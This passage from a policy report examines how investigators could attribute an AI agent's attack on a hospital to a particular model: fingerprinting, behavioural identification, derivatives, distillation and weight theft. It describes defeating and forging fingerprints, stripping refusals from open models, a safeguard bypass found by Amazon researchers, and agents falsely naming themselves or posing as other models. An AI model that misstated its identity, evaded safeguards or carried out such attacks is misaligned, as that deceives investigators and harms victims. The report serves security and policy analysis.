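The tester gives the source model, which is the suspected ancestor, 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions from a public dataset. Using that model's probabilities, the tester keeps questions that the source model confidently gets wrong, whatever order the options come in, and discards those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint. The tester needs only text replies from the suspect model, which answers each question four times with the options in a different order each time. The tester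 then counts how often the suspect model makes the source model's mistakes.

In one demonstration, a fine-tuned relative of a source model from the Chinese Qwen family chose the same option as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions. A newer Qwen model with a separate origin matched the source on 10.

The main experiment paired 56 public models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights. Of the 770 pairs, 98 were related. The method detected 87.8% of these at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs. That 1% is only six or seven pairs, so the false-positive rate is a rough estimate. The method did slightly better, at 93.5%, in a second experiment that varied the models' setup, for example by adding instructions or documents to consult.

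On the main benchmark, the agreement test detected only 19.4% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate. The main reason seems to be that many of the source models received plain text while the suspects received messages formatted as a chat, which can change the first word of a reply even when the answer stays the same. When every model received plain text, the agreement test was slightly better at ranking pairs overall, though Zhang and colleagues' test still detected more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate. Investigators who do not know how an operator has set up a model could therefore easily get a false negative from the agreement test.

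A match on shared mistakes does not prove that anyone copied the weights, because the benchmark counted distilled models as relatives too. Zhang and his co-authors warn against using their score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

Checking many candidates also raises the chance of a false match. If investigators compared the Chengdu agent with 50 unrelated models, each with an independent 1% chance of a false match, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. They should therefore set a stricter threshold when they search widely than when they already have a particular model in mind.

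### A planted memory

Many planted fingerprints work like passwords, but a strange phrase with a fixed reply may attract attention. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) has the model memorize ordinary text instead. The developer fine-tunes its model on 100 passages, such as news stories, and records which ones it used. It also trains a second model on similar passages for comparison.

If the developer later suspects that someone is running a stolen copy, it gives the suspected copy the 100 passages and slightly reworded versions. A model that has memorised a passage assigns the original wording an unusually high probability compared with the rewording. The comparison model shows how large this difference would be for a model trained on similar passages but not these.

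In experiments with four models of 7 billion or 8 billion weights, the method recognised 97–100% of the planted passages while wrongly recognising at most 5% of the others. These rates are for single passages, so a tester with 100 planted passages can be much surer about the model as a whole. But the tester needs the suspect model's probabilities, which a criminal running a stolen copy has no reason to reveal. The method would be most useful if police had seized the server or the thief was selling access through a service that returned probabilities.

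Fingerprints of every kind are weaker against an opponent trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

Claims of ownership can also be false. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a model can work out a natural fingerprint for it and then claim to have made the model. In a business dispute, a cheat would do this to take credit for a good model. After an attack, someone staging a false flag would instead want the model to look like another developer's. Planted fingerprints are harder to claim falsely if the developer can prove it chose the secret before the dispute began.

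### Recognising an agent by what it does

In 2026 researchers began to identify models from how agents behave, which is closer to what a hospital's logs record. An agent's behavior depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and carries out its commands, so the same model can act quite differently in another harness.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models clicking, scrolling and typing during tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. They trained a classifier to identify the models from only these actions and their timing, without questioning the agents. For the most recognisable model, it scored 96% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. But a classifier trained on one harness did little better than guessing on another. Training on both harnesses restored much of the accuracy, so an investigator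 would need examples from whichever harness the attacker was using.

An attacker's commands may be more revealing. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace, a system that identifies an attacking agent's model family using only the commands the agent types on a decoy computer. It was right in 98% of sessions. This is the closest published experiment to the Chengdu evidence, but it covered only one model from each of seven families, in a single attack scenario. It would be harder to pick out one version among many similar ones in a hospital network that nobody had prepared for the experiment.

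Pasquini and his co-authors go further by designing decoys that make agents reveal more about themselves. One decoy offers the agent access keys but first requires it to write several short documents, such as a risk assessment and a note on how to undo a change. Models write these in recognisably different styles. Using the writing alone, the system picked the right model out of 15 in about half of the attacks, compared with 7% for guessing. It reached 90–92% when it also used the names agents gave themselves.

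The agent's writing was almost as useful when the system had not seen its harness or task before, so prose style seems to carry over between harnesses much better than clicking patterns do. Another decoy identified which of four harnesses an agent was using with 92% accuracy, partly by delaying its reply to a request and measuring when the agent's software timed out. The hospital in Chengdu would have needed to install such decoys before the attack. In a small trial on the internet, the decoys have already recorded real attacks, including one that the researchers traced to a DeepSeek model they had not included in their experiments.

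Other methods require investigators to give the agent instructions. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a software tool that rejected any mistake. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, so they tend to make different errors, and they also differ in how they try to correct them. Given six possible models, the method identified the right one 96% of the time with 50 strings and 93% of the time with ten, even though every model except GPT-4o had been told to pose as GPT-4o.

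Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents small programming tasks with built-in complications, such as a temporary failure or a test that contradicted the instructions. Their system used the agents' behavior to identify which of 24 models was running, with 91–99% accuracy depending on the harness. Accuracy fell to about 80% when the experiment also included models that the system had never seen and had to recognize as unknown. They add that similar behavior does not establish that two models have the same weights.

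All of this work has a serious weakness in handling unknown models. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will pick a model on the list even if the real one is missing. The internal OpenAI prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach would have been missing from any outsider's list, and the classifier might well have picked another company's model. Distinctive models are not always easy to recognise as new either. In browsing experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the classifier did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks at flagging one model as unknown, even though that model was the easiest to identify when it was on the classifier's list.

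### The names agents give themselves

Attack traffic may contain a model's name, because some services ask a visiting program to identify itself. Agents often give false names without being told to, so the name is unreliable evidence. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, 32% of attacks included at least one false name. In one attack, a Grok model identified itself 123 times under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings, and gave its true name only once.

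Many of the models gave the same false names. Thirteen of the 15 at some point gave the name of a particular retired Claude model, and 12 gave GPT-4o. These names are probably common in the models' training text, and some models may have picked them up through distillation. An investigator who took the names literally would often blame Anthropic or OpenAI for attacks by other companies' models, including Chinese ones. Blaming American companies for attacks by Chinese models would be awkward when the two governments already suspect each other.

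After the researchers excluded retired models and obvious placeholders, the first plausible name that remained was correct in 89% of attacks. This worked because nobody had told the agents to lie. In a separate experiment, the researchers instructed six models to give a false name. The agents did so 92% of the time, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. A name is therefore fairly good evidence if the attacker is careless, but close to worthless if a careful attacker has told the agent to lie, and investigators may not know which is the case.

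Identification by writing style held up much better in that experiment, falling only from 81% to 77%. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, style analysis identified just 30% of models when most of them were posing as GPT-4o. This may be because Pasquini's decoys prompted for several paragraphs of prose, while Zhao's agents mainly filled in fields for a software tool, which left little room for style. Style analysis may therefore work better on a long ransom note or a set of commented scripts than on a bare list of commands.

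A name can also be wrong because someone between the user and the model has changed it. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot's customers were talking to Claude while the service presented the model as Kimi. A company can also instruct a model to use the company's product name. In both cases the model repeats a name someone gave it, so its answer is not evidence about its weights.

### What the investigators in Chengdu could use

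| Method | What testers need from the known model | What they need from the suspect | Could they use it on the first day? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with a parent | Its replies, plus suitable control models | 500 to 3,000 short replies | No |
| Order of training data, by questioning | Training passages in their original order | Probabilities, or estimates of them, for a large sample of passages | No |
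| Order of training data, from text | The same, and for short texts several retrained copies | A few hundred tokens at best; otherwise a million or more | Perhaps, with the developer's help |
| Shared mistakes | Its probabilities for the answers | Answers to 40 questions in four different orders | No |
| Planted memory | A list of the planted passages | Probabilities for those passages | No |
| Tests that give the agent orders | Results from the same tasks, usually in the same harness | Control over the agent's tasks | No |
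| Style of commands and writing | Examples of attacks by each candidate model | Commands, scripts and messages | Yes, if someone has collected the examples |

The most accurate tests require investigators to query a suspect model, and in Chengdu they would not have one at first. They could start by analyzing the agent's commands and writing, which might narrow the possibilities to a few models. This would take hours if a security company or government laboratory already had a library of sample attacks, and much longer if someone had to build one. The library would also need constant updating because developers release new models every few weeks.

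If the police later found the server or the firm that sold the agent, the stronger tests would become possible. For an open-weight model, investigators in either country could run the agreement and shared-mistakes tests themselves, because anyone can download the candidate parent. For a closed American model, they would need the developer to supply the model's probabilities or training records. A Chinese investigator would therefore need help from the company under suspicion to name such a model with confidence.

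Ordinary detective work may be faster than provenance tests or fingerprinting. In an attack campaign described by Pasquini et al., the security company Palo Alto Networks identified both the DeepSeek model and the harness because the attacker had accidentally left session logs and settings files exposed. Such files can be faked, but so can a writing style, and a file that names the model is much easier to explain to a minister than a correlation of 0.01. Even identifying the model with certainty would not establish who had been running it.

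### How much a match should count

The probability that a match is correct in a real case depends on the test's accuracy in experiments, how likely it seemed before the test that the model was involved, and whether someone was trying to fool the investigators. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that a particular model carried out the Chengdu attack, perhaps because ten models seem equally plausible. Their test detects the model 90% of the time when it was involved and reports a false match 1% of the time when it was not. In 1,000 such investigations, the model would be involved in 100, and the test would detect it in 90 of them. It would also report a match in 9 of the other 900. Of the 99 matches, 90 would be correct, or about 91%:

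(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

Now suppose that operators try to hide their own models or make them look like someone else's. The detection rate falls to 50% and the false-positive rate rises to 10%. In 1,000 investigations, the test would report 50 correct matches and 90 false ones, so a match would be correct only about 36% of the time:

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.36

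Forgery reduces the reliability of a match more than evasion does. If operators only hid their models, lowering the detection rate to 50% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, a match would still be correct about 85% of the time. If they instead only forged fingerprints, raising the false-positive rate to 10% while the detection rate stayed at 90%, a match would be correct only half the time. Yet most published experiments measure false positives with models that nobody has altered to resemble another, so a benchmark's 1% rate may not hold when an attacker is trying to frame a particular country.

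Evasion matters more when the test finds nothing. In the first example, a negative result would reduce the probability that the model was involved from 10% to about 1%. With evasive or forging operators, the probability would fall only to about 6%. A government that denied any connection because of a negative test would be relying on much weaker evidence than it might think.

A different kind of evidence could help more than running the same test again, since a forged fingerprint that passed once would probably pass again. Suppose the first match leaves the probability at 36%, and investigators then find the model's weights on the gang's server. If such a find has the error rates of the first example, and the gang did not plant the file, the probability would rise to about 98%.

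## Modified open-weight models, distilled models and stolen copies

Suppose police in the third country seize the Chengdu gang's server and find a file of weights that closely resemble, but do not exactly match, those of a Chinese company's open-weight model. The file has a name the company has never used. The gang may have changed the model after the company published it, or may have downloaded a version that strangers had already changed. The company can confirm the resemblance, but it has no list of who has copies of its model.

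### From a published model to an attacker's version

The path from the company to the gang could be long. A student in Poland fine-tunes the published model on write-ups of hacking competitions and uploads the result. A programmer in Brazil merges the student's model with another derivative of the same base model, one that writes better scripts. An anonymous user modifies the merged model so that it no longer tends to refuse harmful requests, then uploads it under a new name. The gang downloads this version, compresses it to fit a cheaper server and puts it in a harness. These people may never have spoken to one another, and perhaps only the gang meant harm.

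Merging does less to hide a model's ancestry than one might expect. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If *b* stands for the base model's weights, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the changes that two people made by fine-tuning it, the merged model's weights are:

½(*b* + *d*₁) + ½(*b* + *d*₂) = *b* + ½*d*₁ + ½*d*₂

Averaging halves each set of changes but leaves the base at full strength, so investigators who have the weights would probably recognise the Chinese base more easily than the Polish student's contribution. Other methods are harder to trace. People can also build a model with a new structure from parts of an old one, which Nikolić and colleagues count as derivation too. Their test compares a suspect model's replies with those of a possible parent, and they expect it to miss some derivatives after changes like this or after heavy fine-tuning on large and varied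 data.

A derivative keeps most of the base model's knowledge and many of its flaws. If the published model had a backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that a secret cue sets off, the gang's version might still have it. The safeguards are much less likely to remain, because people often modify a model to remove them.

Attribution should depend partly on what the agent inherited from the base model. If a flaw in that model caused the attack on the hospital, everyone running a derivative of it needs to know, and Beijing would be the natural government to warn others. If the agent attacked because the gang told it to, after an anonymous user had removed its refusals, the Chinese developer's only role was publishing the weights.

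Nobody has a full count of derivatives, since people need not publish the models they modify. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone. According to a Stanford University policy brief, Chinese base models accounted for 63% of the new derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face that month. Both figures are more than a year old and depend largely on uploaders declaring which model they started from. Neither figure shows where the people who modified the models live.

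ThreatDown, a security company, counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the highest monthly figure. If the investigators in Chengdu knew only that the agent ran on a derivative, they could reasonably guess that its base model was Chinese. But uploads are poor evidence of which models attackers use, because criminals choose models for their capabilities and most derivatives probably never cause harm.

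### When a derivative becomes a new model

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 for the EU's AI Act, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations when the original belongs to the most powerful class of models, and a third of 10²³ when it does not. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at the time.

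Nobody who modified the model in the Chengdu chain would come close to using enough computing power to count as a provider under the European rule. Fine-tuning on a few thousand documents takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and averaging two models takes almost none. The Chinese company would be the only provider, although other people made the changes that attracted the gang. The computing power used for a modification can be a poor guide to how much more dangerous it made the model.

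The Commission wrote the rule to allocate regulatory duties such as documentation. It does not determine who is liable for an attack, let alone which government should warn another about one. A rule for the incident channel could instead attribute an incident to whoever last controlled the feature that caused the harm. That would be fairer to the original developer, but investigators would first have to find out why the agent behaved as it did, which may take months.

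Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, seems to have passed the European threshold easily. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Users worked this out within days, partly from a model name in a web address the service used. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had, or about nine times the European threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, the first and usually the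 longest stage of training, but Cursor would almost certainly pass the threshold on that reading too.

Some users thought Cursor had broken Kimi's licence. A post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quoted a clause that requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users to display the Kimi name prominently. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot instead congratulated Cursor, which it said had used Kimi through an American hosting firm, Fireworks AI, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor later trained Composer 2.5 in much the same way. Cursor started from Kimi's open weights, trained the model further on a large collection of code and then rewarded it for completing programming tasks.

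Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model from Moonshot, but did most of the training itself and offers the result to its own customers. If Composer 2 damaged a network in Chengdu, Cursor would also be far more likely than Moonshot to have records of the attack. It would make much more sense for Washington to warn Beijing than to wait for Beijing to report the incident because the original model was Chinese.

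In 2024, researchers with links to China's People's Liberation Army described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built from an early version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model family. Meta said it had not authorised this. If ChatBIT had caused an incident, few people in Washington would have agreed to attribute it to the United States.

### The dispute over Pangu

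Cursor confirmed its model's ancestry when users asked, but Huawei denied that its model was derived from another company's. Outsiders could not settle the dispute, even though anyone could download both models. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descended from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns. It concluded that Huawei had not trained its model from scratch.

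Huawei's AI laboratory denied building Pangu on another company's model. It acknowledged using some of other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the licences. Critics of the analysis also pointed out that the same method gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected were related. A correlation of 0.927 is therefore much weaker evidence that Pangu was built on another model than it seems. The dispute seems to have ended without any neutral body examining Huawei's training records, which would have been much better evidence than a pattern in the weights.

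Huawei and Alibaba are both Chinese, so under an ownership trigger the answer would not have changed which government had to report an incident. If one of the companies had been American, each government could have cited its own experts and waited for the other to send the warning. Investigators should therefore agree on control models before they compare a suspect model with a company's product, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the controls to suit the result.

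### From the base model to the operator

In the earlier example, a match left a 91% chance that a particular model was involved in the Chengdu attack. Suppose that this model is open-weight and that its own developer is responsible for 2% of its misuse, which is an invented figure and probably a generous one. The chance that the developer carried out the attack with it is then:

0.91 × 0.02 ≈ 0.018

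That is less than 2%. If a fifth of the misuse came from people in the developer's country, the chance that the operator was there would still be only about 18%.

The result is very different for a model that only its developer can run, such as an internal prototype. If the developer were responsible for 98% of the incidents involving that model, the same match would leave an 89% chance that the developer was running it. This figure depends on nobody else having the weights. After an undetected theft, the developer would look guilty because investigators would still assume that only it could run the model.

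### Distilled models

A model can also resemble one developer's product while its weights come from another's. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. The resulting model is a derivative of an American one, because its weights began as Llama's, but it learned to reason from R1's answers. Comparing weights would therefore point to the United States, while comparing reasoning style might well point to China. Under the definition of model origin used here, its origin is Llama, although government officials may find that answer unsatisfactory.

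The distillation that governments argue about usually involves closed American models, whose weights Chinese companies do not have. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made similar accusations, and in April the White House took up the accusations in a memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

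On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. They traced the practice back to late 2024 and called distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. The Associated Press (2026) quoted their view that this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker charge than direction, and would not by itself make the companies' conduct attributable to China under the law on state responsibility.

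Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. In April a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry gave a fuller answer after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and American officials accused the company of distilling it from American models. The ministry flatly denied the distillation but also argued that developers in both countries commonly distil models, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both statements could be true, but the second would be a more natural defence for someone who did not want to rely on the denial.

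The Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory within a day, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* adds that Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance. Neither government has given outsiders a way to check its position. The American companies hold the account records and have a commercial reason to accuse their rivals. The Chinese companies could answer many of the charges by letting a neutral examiner inspect their training data. At least some of them probably trained on American models' answers, but it is far less clear how much of their success they owe to this.

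Because a distilled model learns to behave like its source, behavioral tests such as the shared-mistakes test can confuse the two. If the American developer agrees to help, the test based on the order of training data should usually tell them apart, because the second developer trained on the source's answers rather than on the source's training data in its original order.

Suppose a behavioral test matches the Chengdu agent to Claude, but would match three Chinese models distilled from Claude just as well. Without other evidence favoring one of the four, investigators should put the chance that it was Claude itself at only 25%. Whether they accept this calculation may depend on whether they admit that distilled models exist, and the trade dispute over distillation could bias officials on both sides of the hospital investigation. A Chinese official who insists that no Chinese company has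 distilled Claude rules out the most innocent explanation for a Chinese model that behaves like Claude, and is left to conclude that the agent was American. An American official might be tempted to cite the September advisory as a reason to say that any agent resembling an American model was probably a Chinese copy.

Whoever trained and ran a distilled model is legally and practically responsible for an incident involving it. The American developer cannot switch the model off or search its logs for the attack. At most, the developer might find old records of the requests used to train the model, which would help identify the second developer but not the operator. Washington could still offer this information, and it might be quite useful in the Chengdu case, but Beijing would have to accept evidence of a practice it denies.

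### How a developer might notice a theft

A thief who copies the weights themselves gets the whole model, including abilities the developer's safeguards normally block. The developer's best chance to notice is during the theft. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte or more, so copying them out involves an unusually large transfer unless the thief does it slowly. Security staff might also notice an unfamiliar program reading the servers that hold the weights, or an employee opening files their job does not require. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, warned that if AI advanced quickly, protecting weights adequately would require heavy investment starting immediately.

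Data on ordinary intrusions suggest that a developer could take anywhere from days to more than a year to discover a theft. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders had typically been inside the network for 11 days before anyone noticed, and 57% of the victims first heard of the intrusion from an outsider. Skilled spies can go unnoticed for much longer. Google, which owns Mandiant, reported in September 2025 that suspected Chinese hackers using a program called Brickstorm had stayed in American organisations' networks for an average of 393 days, often longer than the victims kept the logs that would have shown how the hackers got in. These figures leave out intrusions that were never found, so the real times are probably longer.

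Theft by an employee can be harder to detect than theft by a hacker. Axios noted in its April report that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecutors said he had begun copying files in May 2022, and Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, did not find out until December 2023. He took designs for chips and data-centre software rather than a model's weights.

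A developer that misses the theft may not see the copy in use either. The founders of Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at a leading laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. The founders were baffled that anyone expected thieves to reveal what they had stolen. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia would not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computing infrastructure to compete with OpenAI on price. It would have more reason to use the model secretly, where no one could question it.

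If police seized a suspected copy, the developer could help them check it without handing over the weights. It could give them the hash of its own file, a short code that a standard formula produces from a file, and they could compare it with the hash of the file on the server. Matching hashes would show that the files were identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a thief could defeat this check by compressing the model. The developer would then have to rely on a planted fingerprint or compare the weights itself.

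### What has leaked so far

As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because intruders can stay hidden for a long time and victims gain little by admitting a theft. The confirmed leaks involved weights that a developer had already sent to other people. Meta's first Llama model spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

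In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu", and other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model, which the company had trained starting from Meta's Llama 2. An attack with miqu would therefore have involved an American base model, a French derivative, a customer's employee and an operator who could have been anywhere.

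In April 2026 people outside Anthropic gained access to Claude Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, cites reports that three individuals were involved. Lindner, a security expert, told Fortune (2026) that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing, and he meant access to the model, not possession of its weights.

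### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Two months later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, and some reports connected this to China. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

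Anthropic attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting the vulnerability. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. This supports the company's view that the bypass was minor. It also means that investigators could have learned very little about which model was behind an attack that used only those abilities.

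Albergotti (2026) reported another explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One person familiar with the matter told him the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, described the suspicion as a belief that a China-linked group had already used the bypass Amazon found.

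The suspicion may have involved one of Anthropic's customers. *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, in Asia Business Daily, cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given 50 more organisations access to Mythos without promptly telling the government. Officials checking the additions found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links with China. Anthropic revoked the company's access as soon as this came to light, according to the same newspaper's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. South Korea's three main operators all denied being the company, and one said it had never applied for access.

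The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic warned of a risk rather than reporting an incident. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. By late July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the withdrawal as a response to "a hacking incident linked to China". None of the June accounts supports that wording. They describe a bypass that an American company found, an unexplained suspicion about access and a customer with alleged Chinese connections. No public evidence shows that anyone hacked Anthropic or stole the weights.

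Within only six weeks, people were treating one anonymous source's suspicion as an actual incident and attributing it to China. If someone had attacked an American hospital with a similar model that July, officials might have remembered the "Chinese hack" of Mythos as established fact and started their investigation from that assumption.

### Reporting a theft before any harm

If thieves took a leading model's weights, the developer's government would have to decide whether to tell the other government before anyone had used them. AI incidents include events that threaten serious harm, so a theft can qualify by itself. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisional recommendations from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh list the spread of stolen weights among non-state groups as a reason to contact the other government quickly. Under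 their proposal, notification would be voluntary and the channel would not deal with attribution. The two governments seem to share the concern about non-state groups. At their May 2026 summit, they discussed a protocol for keeping such groups from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported for Reuters.

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which the United States and China have both joined, already contains a similar duty. After a theft, a government must take steps to inform other countries that appear to be concerned "as soon as possible", even if nobody has built a weapon. The case for early notice is in one respect stronger for model weights, because thieves can copy them endlessly and police can't be sure they have recovered every copy. Once a model is out of its developer's control, other countries can only prepare, for instance by fixing the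 kinds of software flaws it is good at finding.

Reporting a theft early would also protect the reporting country. If a stolen American model attacked the hospital in Chengdu a month after Washington had reported the theft, Beijing would have a reason to look for the thieves before suspecting an American agency. If Washington first reported the theft after the attack, the report would sound like an excuse. Even with an early report, a very suspicious official might still wonder whether Washington had invented the theft as an alibi. The developer could reduce that suspicion by depositing evidence of the theft with someone both governments trusted, though few candidates come to mind.

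The most obvious objection is that the recipient may be the thief. If American investigators suspected a Chinese intelligence agency, a prompt warning to Beijing would alert the agency, which could then destroy evidence or abandon servers the investigators were watching. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from the channel and leave them to other mechanisms. This is sensible, but officials would then have to decide who stole the model before they knew whether to report the theft.

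A warning could also make the theft worse. If criminals had taken the weights and Beijing did not know, Chinese intelligence agencies would learn from the warning that they could get a leading American model by finding the gang and paying it. American agencies would be just as interested in a stolen Chinese model. The sender could leave out technical details, but the most valuable information in the warning would be that the weights had been stolen.

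Developers might become more reluctant to report suspected thefts, even to their own government. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model in June. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with officials. A company that found signs of an intruder near its weights, but no proof that the intruder had copied them, could easily decide to investigate for a few more weeks before reporting it. Governments would need to promise that reporting a suspected theft would not automatically lead to a ban.

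The usefulness of a warning also depends on the age of the stolen model. Moonshot claimed world-class performance for Kimi K3, so a criminal with an American model from a year earlier might have little that he could not download for free. If the developer took 393 days to discover the theft, a warning might only cause embarrassment. A warning could be much more useful if thieves took an unreleased model with hacking abilities that no public model has, and the developer noticed within a week.

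A duty to report thefts would therefore be worth having for models far more capable than any openly available one, when the developer has good reason to think the weights have left its control. It should apply whether the thief is unknown or clearly a criminal, but not when the notifying state has solid evidence that the other state's government was responsible. Some guilty governments would learn from these warnings that their theft had been detected. That drawback seems acceptable, because a state will usually guard a model it has stolen, while a gang may sell copies to anyone, including people who want to attack hospitals in both countries.

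## How uncertain attribution weakens the duty to notify

A government could promise to report every incident involving its own models, say nothing about the Chengdu attack, and break no promise. It would only have to be unsure whose model the attackers had used. The argument that such doubt weakens a duty to notify has four premises:

1. A duty limited to a party's own models applies only once that party believes the model is its own.
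2. Early evidence often leaves this open.
3. While it is open, nobody can show that silence is a breach.
4. Notifying is costly, because it can bring blame and claims for damages and can expose intelligence sources.

If all four are true, the duty is weakest in unclear incidents, which are also the ones the other government is most likely to misread.

### What the duty depends on

In practice, a government's duty to notify would begin at some degree of belief that an incident involves one of its models. If a treaty required it to report every such incident whatever it believed, it would be in breach whenever a stolen copy it did not know about did damage abroad, and Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to accept that. A government that puts the chance that the model is its own at 36% would have to notify if the treaty requires only reasonable suspicion, but not if the treaty requires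 it to think this more likely than not.

Different wording could also remove the first premise. Article 2 of the 1971 agreement doesn't require the weapon to belong to the government that reports it, so the argument would fail against an AI duty written the same way. The argument does apply to the kind of duty Bessent seems to have had in mind, and to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which covers only activities under the reporting state's jurisdiction or control. Governments have a practical reason to prefer the narrower kind of duty, since a promise to report everything they learn would include what their spies learn.

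### How long the doubt lasts

Victims sometimes take a long time to realise they have been attacked. Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, 2020). In other cases, victims know they have been attacked but not by whom. Malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Five days later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) described many leads "but no conclusive attribution".

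The second premise is much weaker for models that run on a developer's own servers. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no doubt whose agent was involved once it found the incident in its records. With a hosted model, a government that says it is unsure may not have asked the developer.

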